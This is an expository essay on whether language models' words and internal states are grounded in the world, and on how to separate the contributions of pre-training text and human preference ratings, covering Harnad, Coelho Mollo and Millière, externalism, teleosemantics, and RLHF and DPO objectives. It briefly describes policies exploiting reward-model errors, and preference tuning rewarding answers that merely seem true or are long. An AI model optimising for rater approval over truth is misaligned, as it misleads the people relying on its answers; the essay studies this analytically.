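# Separating grounding from human feedback and from text statistics in language models

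## What grounding means and how text and human ratings enter a model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually adjust it, partly using judgments from people who compare its answers. Grounding is the connection between words, or the model's internal states, and the things in the world they are about. A chatbot that has never been near rain answers most questions about rain correctly, so its training connects it to rain at least indirectly. That connection could come from the text, the human judgments, or both. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about how much each source contributes, and even the question of how to measure this requires some background.

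### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning human readers give them. He was criticizing the artificial intelligence of the time, which stored knowledge as discrete symbols and manipulated them by explicit rules. The rules depended only on the symbols' shapes, so a clerk who knew no Chinese could have applied them to Chinese characters.

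Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every look-up leads from one unreadable string to another. This is hard, but codebreakers have done something like it with ancient languages by drawing on their first language and a lifetime of experience. Harnad then imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought this was impossible because the definitions lead only to more definitions, and he thought a purely symbolic program was in this position.

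Harnad proposed grounding symbols through the senses. A system would need "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of what an object projects onto the sensory surfaces, and "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish a category, such as horses, from things that resemble it. Elementary symbols would name those categories and combine into longer descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z." He suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning the sensory features.

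Language models are neural networks without sensory input. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way Harnad's symbols were, but they are still shaped only by text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) name the updated worry, which is whether the vectors of a model trained on text are ever about dogs or uranium, or only about the words "dog" and "uranium".

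### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about language models comes from that. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings.

*Referential grounding* connects a representation to a thing or property in the world. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it because both are about the city. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a representation to sensory or motor representations inside the same system, as when the concept of football draws on how a kick feels and how a pitch looks. Harnad's solution uses this kind of grounding. *Relational grounding* connects words to other words. For example, someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried men connects "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "man". *Communicative grounding* is the work speakers do to establish that they understand each other, for instance by asking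 someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark. *Epistemic grounding* connects expressions to a store of information. In MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, that store was a hand-built base of medical rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Sensorimotor grounding links one internal representation to another but doesn't explain how the sensory one came to be about anything. A knowledge base consists of more symbols. Two speakers can settle on a shared use of a word only if their representations already have content. Relational grounding may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning arguably consists entirely of the inferences they permit, but most words are not like this. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps this conclusion. Cojocariu, a critic, accepts in *How Do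 We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but denies that anyone has shown that language models possess it.

No test directly measures the kind of grounding that matters most in the argument. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and training selected it because it carries that information. The second condition gives the state what may be called a *world-involving function*, a job whose success depends on how the world is and not only on which words follow which. An experiment can check whether a state carries information and whether changing the state changes the answer, but the state's function depends partly on its history and partly on philosophical theory. The other four kinds of grounding are easier to measure, but the measurements are less informative.

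| Kind of grounding | What a study can score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Accuracy of statements about the world; whether an internal state carries a fact and affects the answer | Whether training gave the state the job of carrying that fact |
| Sensorimotor | Agreement with people's ratings of how strongly they see, hear, smell or handle the thing a word names | Whether anything lies behind the agreement except descriptions of experience |
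| Relational | Similarity of word vectors; judgments about which sentence follows from which | Any link that leaves language |
| Communicative | How often a model asks for clarification or confirms a shared understanding | Whether its words are about the things under discussion |
| Epistemic | Match between answers and the entries of a knowledge base | How the entries connect to the world |

A model can improve on one row without improving on another. For example, training on human ratings could make a model ask many more clarifying questions without making it any more accurate about geography.

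### From raw text to a tuned model

The first stage of training, pre-training, uses text alone. The network starts with random parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior), computes a probability for every possible next token in a passage, and then receives a small correction that makes the token that really came next more probable. The quantity that training drives down is the next-token loss:

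$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})\right]$$

Here $s$ is a passage of $k$ tokens from the training data $D$, and $p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to token $t$ given all the tokens before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if its probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

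The formula does not depend on whether a sentence is true, so it rewards correctly predicting a false sentence that appears a thousand times in the data as much as a true one that appears equally often. Information about the world enters through the text, because people who perceive and act wrote it. In a summary for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the text "bears the world's imprint." This stage produces the *base model*, which continues text. If someone types a question, it may respond with an answer or with more questions.

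Everything after that is post-training. It commonly begins with *instruction tuning*, where developers continue training the model on pairs of an instruction and a good answer. This training still uses a next-token loss, but on text that someone chose as an example of how to respond. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists the limits of this method. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness, no single answer is correct. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

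*Preference tuning* exploits this. Raters see a prompt with two answers, usually both written by models, and pick one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the output of 21 language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model answered with only the name Jacob Zuma. Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, and the comparison itself records only that choice, which is a single bit.

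From many such choices the developers train a *reward model*, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subscripts mark the winning and the losing answer. When two answers have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. They choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time when it leads by one point and about 88% of the time when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. The reward model can therefore only rank answers, and it has no zero point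 at which an answer counts as acceptable or true.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward model then steers the language model. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of *policy* and the symbol $\pi$, writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization adjusts the parameters in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective also contains a penalty:

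$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The prompts $x$ come from a distribution $\rho$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the instruction-tuned model from which this stage starts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for the answer and the reference model's. A large $\tau$ keeps the new model close to the reference model. Developers need some constraint like this because the reward model only estimates how people would rate an answer. Without it, training tends to find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.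 These answers are often repetitive or very wordy, and people judge them to be poor.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best policy under the penalized objective is a reweighted copy of the reference model, so an answer's reward corresponds, up to a constant for each prompt, to the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. DPO puts that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices. The human data is the same set of choices between pairs of answers.

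### Why the two sources are hard to separate

Human ratings mostly act on models that text has already shaped. Pre-training on text shapes the model that writes the candidate answers, and the penalty then keeps the tuned model near that starting point. The reward model is usually also a pretrained language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where the features $\phi$ come from pre-training and the ratings determine only the weights $\eta$. For a model like LLaMA 7B, the ratings would then set 4,096 weights on features learned from text. In practice, developers let the ratings adjust the deeper parameters too, but these also start from their pretrained values. If a reward model favors accurate answers about South Africa, the ratings may only have put weight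 on a distinction the model had already learned from text.

Raters also rely on secondhand knowledge. Most people know who governs South Africa because they read or heard it, not because they have met Cyril Ramaphosa. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the similar example of enriched uranium, which most people know about without ever having been near any. A rating on such a question gives the model knowledge that also went into its training text. The training text, in turn, contains many firsthand reports of events. The distinction between text and ratings is therefore not the same as the distinction between hearsay and experience. Some ratings do rest on direct experience, such as a judgment of how well a passage describes the smell of coffee, but a preference label has the same form whether or not experience informed it.

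Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted a large amount of chatbot output online, and web text collected after that date contains some of it. Because those chatbots had been through preference tuning, a recent base model can carry traces of human ratings that its own developers never collected, so it is not a clean example of a model without them. Base models from before 2022 are cleaner but much weaker.

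A released chat model has typically gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, and the preferences may not come from people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model compares the answers. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, consists of such machine judgments. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, an automatic checker scores the answer, for example by running a program against tests. Liu and colleagues treat this last method as a complement to RLHF, suited to mathematics and code, where a machine can check correctness. It may also improve accuracy considerably without any rater. Comparing a released base model with its chat version therefore measures the combined effect of whichever of these methods were used.

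*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes two signals in human preference data. The answers show what people say, and the judgments between them show what people like to be told. But the answers show what people say only if people wrote them. When models wrote them, as in PRISM, training on the preferred answers also passes on those models' habits and knowledge. An improvement after tuning might then come from sentences GPT-4 wrote and have little to do with the raters' choices.

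Finally, raters' choices mix content with style. The rater who preferred the answer about Ramaphosa may have cared about the correct name, the careful tone, or just getting a full sentence. *GeoArena* (2025) collected human votes on how models reason about geography, and added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model to separate the effects of style from each model's ability. Length had a coefficient of 0.526, so one unit of the normalized length measure multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.7. Giving GPS coordinates, about the easiest thing to check in such an answer, had a coefficient of only 0.06, and headers and bold text counted slightly against an answer. Longer answers may contain more evidence, and the regression doesn't show how much of the length was padding. But a model tuned on votes like these will learn to write long answers, and if a grounding test favors long answers,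 the model's score will rise because of length alone.

### The quantity to measure

What follows from all this is that a before-and-after comparison is not enough. The useful comparison is between two copies of the same model, tuned in the same way, one on human ratings and the other on a *control signal*, a substitute for the ratings that has the same form but leaves the human judgment out. Write $M_0$ for the starting model, $T$ for the tuning procedure, $H$ for the human ratings, $C$ for the control signal and $G$ for a score on some test of grounding. The quantity is

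$$\Delta = G\big(T(M_0,H)\big)-G\big(T(M_0,C)\big)$$

Both copies are trained on the same prompts and answer pairs, with the same penalty and the same amount of training. Both retain whatever the base model learned from text, including any chatbot output in it, and both are exposed to the same model-written answers. Any difference between them is due to the judgments, apart from random variation between training runs, which can be estimated by repeating the runs.

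What the increment measures depends on the control. Random labels show what tuning does when the judgments carry no information. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit to coin flips gives every answer the same score, so with enough data the penalized objective leaves the model unchanged, while tuning on real ratings changes it. A reward for length also changes the model, and subtracting its effect removes one effect of style. In an invented example, a model answers 75 of 100 factual questions correctly after tuning on human ratings, 60 after tuning on random labels and 68 after tuning on a reward for length. The increment is 15 points against the random control and 7 against the length control. Both figures are correct, and researchers who report only one should name the control.

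Such a result shows what percentage of a model's grounding comes from ratings only if text and ratings contribute independently. Here they do not, because the 15 points that ratings add depend on the text training too. In the invented example, the model scores 60 after training on text and 75 after ratings are added. An untrained network scores 0 with or without ratings, because it produces gibberish and raters have nothing to choose between. If we count text first, as in training, ratings supply 15 of the 75 points, or 20%. If we count ratings first, they supply nothing. Averaging over both orders, a standard way of dividing joint credit (the Shapley value), gives 10%. Nothing in the data favors one of these percentages over the others.

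The increment avoids this because it measures only what human ratings added to one model, by one procedure, on one test, against one control. It can be negative, and it can change with the starting model. For example, a base model that already gets 95 of 100 questions right can gain at most 5 points. A study could test for independence by repeating the comparison on several starting models of different quality. If the increment $\Delta$ were the same each time, it would begin to make sense to talk about shares.

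## The philosophical dispute over whether ratings connect a model to the world

A higher score after tuning on human ratings shows that the ratings changed something. Whether they gave the model's words or internal states any more connection to the world depends on what referential grounding requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that text already supplies the connection before the model is tuned on ratings. Others hold that ratings add a part of the connection that text lacks, and still others that grounding requires a body with senses.

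### The octopus and the uranium

The best-known argument against grounding from text alone is a thought experiment from Bender and Koller (2020), recounted in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026). Two castaways on separate islands talk through an underwater cable, which an octopus taps. The octopus cannot observe either island, but it learns to predict the messages and then tries to pass for one of the castaways. Bender and Koller concluded that its replies have no connection to what the castaways are discussing, because it had access only to the form of the messages. They took meaning to be a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

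The octopus story conflates two complaints. The first is that the octopus lacks access to current facts. If one castaway asks whether the other can see a sail, the octopus can only send the kind of reply that usually follows such a question, because no sail can affect what it sends. Bender and Koller also conclude that the octopus's word "sail" is not about sails, but this doesn't follow from the lack of access. A prisoner in a windowless cell can't tell whether it is raining, but she still means rain by "rain".

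Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the complaint about meaning with the example of enriched uranium. People who know of it only secondhand can still refer to it, because they learned the word through a chain of testimony that leads back to people who handled it. People also learn "democracy" and "university" through social practice rather than by encountering an object. On this view, a language model is one more link in the chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that form and meaning separate as cleanly as the octopus story requires. The order of the verbs in "veni, vidi, vici" follows the order of the events, and words for closely related things tend to appear close together, so form itself carries information about the world.

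In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad answered a correspondent who had compared language models to blind people, who know a lot about color from what sighted people tell them. Harnad agreed that language can ground words indirectly, but said that some words must be grounded directly. He and his colleagues had found that someone who already knows a set of about 1,000 words can learn every other word in a dictionary from definitions. Those 1,000 need direct grounding, which for Harnad means being able to recognize and handle the things they name. Blind people can learn from sighted people, he argued, because they can build on their own direct experience, which a model that only handles text lacks.

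This is a good objection to the uranium example, because someone who reads about uranium has already learned "rock" and "heavy" by handling rocks. The example shows that a person can learn any one word without direct contact with what it refers to, but not that she can learn all words that way. In their summary for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's contact with the world. But they think the chain still ends in direct contact, by the people who wrote the text, and that a meaning acquired through others is still a meaning. The main disagreement is over whether the system itself must have that direct contact. Harnad thinks it must, because he is asking what words mean *to* a system. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they make no claim about understanding,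 so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

### Words that arrive with their reference

A different defense of text alone comes from externalism, the view in philosophy of language that facts outside a speaker's head fix what her words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that the strings in a model's training text have natural histories, since people wrote "Peano" to talk about Peano. They argue that this history may be enough for the model's own uses of the word to refer to him. The idea goes back to Saul Kripke, who held that a name spreads from speaker to speaker along a chain that preserves its reference. Cappelen and Dever apply it to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). In their example, a speaker can talk about zebras because she belongs to a communicative chain that began with zebras. They hold that a symbol's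 role in a neural network's calculations doesn't determine what it refers to.

If this is right, the base model's word "zebra" already refers to zebras, so human ratings add nothing to reference. Tuning can only change which sentences the model produces about zebras.

It is less clear whether a model can join such a chain. Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, and it is doubtful that a base model intends anything. According to Reynolds, Pepp (2025) replies that we shouldn't look to intentions to explain a model's reference. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist point but objects that it leaves reference too thin, because tracing an output back to past human use doesn't explain how the inherited reference guides what the model does.

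The externalist argument is about words, while much of the dispute over ratings is about a model's internal states. A photocopy of a page on zebras is about zebras, but nothing in the photocopier represents a zebra. Similarly, someone could accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about a model's output and still doubt that anything inside the model is about the world.

Another argument for text alone concerns the model's internal states. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) develops Søgaard's suggestion that the patterns in which words occur together match the patterns in which things occur together, and that a model's words have their meanings because of this match. The paper presents this as a solution to Harnad's problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such matches are too easy to find. Given enough freedom in choosing which vector stands for which object, one can find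 a structural match between almost any two collections of the same size. Something else has to pick out the right match, and they look for it in the model's history.

### The argument from selection

Their full argument has five steps.

1. An internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and selection kept it for doing so.
2. The states of a text-trained model carry information about the world, because people who dealt with the world wrote the text.
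3. Training is a process of selection. It stabilizes internal states that help the model succeed.
4. In some kinds of training, success depends on how the world is, and not only on which words follow which.
5. So some states of models with that kind of training represent things in the world, and the outputs those states cause are about those things.

Step 1 comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers first worked out for animals. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Every effect carries information about its cause in this way, so if carrying information were enough for representation, representations would be everywhere and could never be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, but they can also respond when someone looks at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see edges that are not there. To call that response a mistake,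 we need a standard for what the neurons are supposed to do. Teleosemantics bases that standard on history. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. Similarly, the edge neurons are supposed to signal edges because selection kept them for doing so.

Step 2 repeats the testimony reply. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is not obvious because a base model's training rewards only next-token prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function from its *ultimate* one. The proximate function of a language model is always to predict tokens, which are part of language. But predicting tokens can serve an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, and success at that depends on the world.

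The clearest case is preference tuning, and they illustrate it with a toy example. Take a model that has been through pre-training and instruction tuning. Judges compare pairs of its answers by a single criterion: which answer contains more truth and less falsehood. Then tune the model on their choices with DPO, which makes the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

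The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the winning answer $y_w$ relative to the losing answer $y_l$, compared with where it started. Suppose judges are comparing answers about the distance to the Moon, and they prefer 384,000 kilometers to 150,000. Everything in the formula is a probability of some text, except for the labels $w$ and $l$. The Moon's actual distance affects the loss only through those labels, because it is the reason the judges preferred the first answer. If some internal state tends to differ between true and false answers, updates over many such pairs will strengthen its influence, because that influence makes the winners more probable. Training has then selected the state for carrying information about the world, and step 4 holds.

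Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd for tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", to make the difference between having content and having none, when the models' impressive abilities come from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any. A small amount of tuning can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it barely changes performance, so the size of the improvement after tuning does not measure how much referential grounding it added.

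The argument applies only where accuracy is among the criteria. Judges who compared answers purely for politeness would give the model no states whose function is to track the Moon. The argument also doesn't require a human judge, because an answer key that marked the same answers as winners would select the same states for the same reason. The toy case therefore supports grounding through training against a standard that depends on the world, and human ratings are one way to apply such a standard.

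### How much the base model already has

The 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gave ratings a larger role than the later versions do. Its abstract singled out models tuned with RLHF as having the features needed for grounding. The second source of world-involving functions it proposed was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. For instance, a prompt might give the red-green-blue coordinates of several named colors and then ask for those of "cyan". The correct answer depends on which color cyan is. Last, the preprint speculated that pre-training might also provide such functions in narrow domains, such as records of games.

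The revised text presents an argument from post-training and one from pre-training as complementary. In the abstract of the published version (February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that language models can meet both conditions, and they don't mention RLHF. In their blog summary, however, they still call the appeal to fine-tuning their most straightforward argument and offer the one from pre-training "more tentatively".

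The argument from pre-training is that the best way to predict text about a domain can be to track the domain itself. A model trained only on lists of moves in a board game will predict better if its internal states track the position of the pieces, and experiments on the game Othello suggest that this happens. Training then preserves those states because they carry information about the position. The proximate function of predicting the next token of notation thus gives rise to an ultimate function that concerns the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière insist that pieces and positions are outside language, even if the model only receives them as notation.

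Games suit this argument unusually well because the rules settle which moves are legal and most recorded games follow them. Ordinary text is different because it also records false beliefs. To predict the next sentence on a flat-earth forum, a model has to track what flat-earthers say, and an internal state that tracked the Earth's actual shape would often be a worse guide. Pre-training on mixed text presumably selects for some states that track the world and others that track what particular kinds of writers believe. It is hard to tell from the loss alone which kind a given state is.

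Extra sensory input doesn't automatically ground a model. CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions, receives plenty of information about the world through the photographs. But its training rewards only the matching, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives CLIP's internal states any function beyond matching.

If the argument from pre-training succeeds, what ratings add depends on the topic. They may add nothing to reference for Othello, but they could supply most of the pressure toward accuracy on topics where text is full of false claims stated confidently.

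### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection, but concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters and never acquires one of its own. Teleosemantics earned its credibility on animals like the frog. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows or pellets goes hungry, so the world itself does the selecting, and it acts directly on the animal that has the detector. In RLHF, the model is what changes, but the standard comes from raters, who have lived in the world. Although their judgments bring in norms such as factual accuracy, the model receives only a number attached to a piece of text.

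Coelho Mollo and Millière anticipate part of this. They hold that a model's dependence on people explains how its states came to have content, but doesn't show that the content exists only as someone's interpretation.

A dog trained to find explosives gains nothing from the explosives themselves. It gets a treat when its handler judges that it was right. Yet its response to the scent plainly has the function of detecting explosives, so a system can have a function of its own even when someone else sets the standard. This counts against the part of Cojocariu's argument that concerns where the standard comes from. He also thinks selection has to take place in a medium that brings the system into contact with the thing represented. The example doesn't undermine that point, because the dog smells the explosive and a text-only model has nothing comparable.

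Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and dust storms have replaced rain. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air. He argues that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world itself.

The example shows that the model cannot notice the change, but it is less clear that its words have stopped referring. Telling someone on Mars to step outside for fresh air is terrible advice because of what "outside" refers to. Reynolds treats referring and noticing errors as separate achievements. A system has *corrective control* if it has live routes to detect and repair a new error, and grounding its words doesn't provide such routes. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from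 a calibrated instrument or from a text-only model that has produced a plausible number, but only the instrument has checks that could expose a mistake. The model on Mars, like the octopus, lacks corrective control.

Ratings could change the model's behavior on Mars. If the settlers compared its answers, they would mark down the advice about fresh air, and further tuning would make that advice rarer, even if no one on Mars had written any new text. Cojocariu would say that the connection is still the settlers'. But the ratings would let the present state of the world influence the model in a way the old training text could not, which matters to anyone trying to separate grounding from feedback and grounding from text.

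Cojocariu also objects more generally that a test conducted in language can only check whether a system's text is good enough, so a sufficiently accurate copy of how people write would pass without being grounded. He thinks better tools for inspecting the model's internals would not help either. Rhee points out that we are in much the same position with other people. We never inspect what goes on privately in them when they say "Paris", and we judge that they refer to Paris from how they use the word and respond to correction. Cojocariu can answer that we know other people have bodies and a history of encounters. That is true, but it means we are relying on what we know about their bodies and not on the conversation.

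*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the related worry that teleosemantics in general may not explain how representation starts, because it explains what a state represents once a system already uses its states in an organized way. A defender of model grounding could reply that pre-training builds that organization before any rating arrives. But preference tuning would then act on states that text has already organized, which again makes it hard to credit ratings with the model's whole connection to the world.

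### Truth or the appearance of truth

The toy case stipulates that judges rank answers solely by how much truth they contain, but real raters can only rank by what they believe, or by what convinces them in the time they have. Cojocariu says RLHF selects for "text that satisfies grounded evaluators". This objection is more serious for Coelho Mollo and Millière than the one about bodies, because it arises within their own theory. On that theory, a state's function is whatever selection kept it for, so it matters whether that was tracking the truth or tracking what raters would accept.

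Consider a question with one true and one false answer, and let $q$ be the share of raters who pick the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the true answer's lead in reward is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $\tau=1$ and ample data, tuning then has a simple effect on the odds that the model gives the true answer and not the false one:

$$\text{odds after tuning} = \text{odds before tuning}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

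If 90% of raters pick the true answer, its odds rise ninefold. If raters are guessing, $q$ is 0.5 and the odds don't change. If a persuasive false answer leaves only 30% of raters picking the true one, the true answer's odds fall to 0.43 times what they were. Truth affects training only through $q$, so a false answer's odds also rise ninefold if 90% of raters pick it.

A frog's eye responds to any small dark moving thing, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the detector represents flies or just small dark moving things. Those who say it represents flies can point out that only flies fed the frog, so responding to pellets that looked like flies would not have kept the detector going. Preference tuning has no such difference in benefit, because an answer that merely looks true to the rater earns the full reward.

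Ratings may still select for truth, depending on why the raters chose as they did. Raters who know who governs South Africa prefer the right name because they know it, and they would have preferred a different name if someone else had taken office. In this case, the facts help explain the result of training. When raters have no idea of the answer, as with the yield of an obscure chemical reaction, the facts don't explain their choices, and confident prose probably explains a lot. On this way of applying the theory, the same tuning run gives a model states selected for truth on some topics and for plausibility on others. How often real raters know the answer is an empirical question.

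Coelho Mollo and Millière think general worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain behavior. On that approach, researchers can test whether a model's state tracks the truth or what convinces raters, because the two predict different mistakes. They could have two groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers, one with reference works and the other from memory, and tune a copy of the model on each group's choices. Comparing the copies on questions that the raters working from memory usually get wrong would be more informative than measuring a rise in average accuracy. If the copy tuned on those raters' choices repeats their errors even on questions the training pairs did not cover, that would be evidence that the state tracks what convinces raters. If it mostly gives true answers, tuning has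 probably strengthened a state that already tracked the truth, and the raters' correct choices outweighed their errors.

### Functions from present use

Butlin's work on whether machines can share our concepts, like Coelho Mollo and Millière's work, derives a state's function from training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes using *deployment functions* instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, regardless of what its training rewarded. A component has a deployment function if it contributes to the function of the whole system.

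An obvious problem is that no engineer knows what most components of a neural network do. Hurshman (2024) argued that these components therefore can't get functions from anyone's intentions. The answer in the abstract uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

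This changes the conclusion about truth and appearance. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, a component that contributes by carrying facts has the function of carrying them. It malfunctions when it carries what raters like to hear instead, even if raters rewarded that for months. A base model put to the same use would have the same kind of function without any ratings. The argument for this change is practical, since people who study a model's internals mostly want to know how its parts contribute to its current use. The drawback is that content then depends on people's purposes, so a change of use can change the content. That is hard to reconcile with Coelho Mollo and Millière's aim of showing that a model's states can mean something regardless of how anyone outside interprets them.

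Rhee's proposal keeps the training history but treats reference as usually a *profile*, a bundle of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that together converge on something. This differs from the single line between word and object that the phrase "hooking onto the world" suggests. Someone who refers to Paris can tell the French city from the one in Texas, come back to it later in a conversation and take a correction about it. On this account, language models have at most a derivative form of reference, built from the traces that human practice has left in language. A model can have some parts of a profile and lack others, so ratings might improve its handling of corrections without affecting its ability to tell the two cities apart.

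### Which findings could matter

The positions differ in what they imply about ratings, and several of them are out of reach of any test on a finished model.

| Position | What ratings add | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière on post-training | World-involving functions, on topics where raters reward accuracy | Tuned models follow raters into their characteristic errors; tuning leaves fact-carrying states without influence on answers |
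| The same authors on pre-training | Less, where prediction has already selected states that follow the facts | Base models predict well in closed domains such as games without any such states |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Nothing, since words arrive with their reference | No test score; only an argument about what reference requires |
| Harnad | Nothing, for a model that only handles text | No result from a text-only model |
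| Cojocariu | Nothing, since the connection stays with the raters | No test conducted in language |
| Deployment functions | Nothing directly, though they may make components better at their job | Training history explains a model's failures better than its present use does |
| Reynolds | Better conversational fit before better answerability to the facts | Preference feedback helps equally on every kind of task |

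Reynolds makes the most directly testable prediction. He calls an output *answerable* to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. Each addition to a model should then help mainly on tasks that need the particular connection it provides. Looking up documents should help when the model lacks a record, and human preferences should make answers suit the conversation more readily than they make them answerable. If every addition helped equally on all tasks, that would count against his account. Researchers can test this prediction without first settling the dispute about reference.

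Coelho Mollo and Millière's own view also makes grounding depend partly on a model's training history, which tests on the finished model cannot reveal. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully tuned model. It would have the same internal states and give the same answers to every question, but they hold that it would lack referential grounding, at least until some further training, because nothing had selected its states for anything. In a variant, a model that has only been through pre-training ends up by luck with the parameters of a tuned one. It would have whatever grounding pre-training can give, but none of what the tuned model got from ratings. The two models would score the same on any test. To find out what ratings contributed to grounding in this sense, researchers have to study the training itself: which judgments were used,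 what the raters knew when they made them, and which internal states changed as a result.

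## Theoretical limits on what text and preference labels can teach

Computer scientists have tried to turn the octopus argument into theorems. Their results depend heavily on how they define what a learner receives and what counts as success. Preference labels have a different kind of limit, which comes from information theory and is easier to calculate.

### What tests of code reveal

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner that reads source code but never sees a program run. They argued that it could not learn what the programs output. One reply is that the tests programmers write provide evidence about what expressions in the code mean, since a line such as "assert x == 3" is usually true where it appears. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could work out about meaning from unlimited evidence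 of this kind.

In their model, a learner with unlimited time and memory can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It has to build a representation of each expression after finitely many questions. It succeeds if the representations are enough to tell, in every context, whether two expressions have the same value.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first match. That position is the same for all expressions with equal values.

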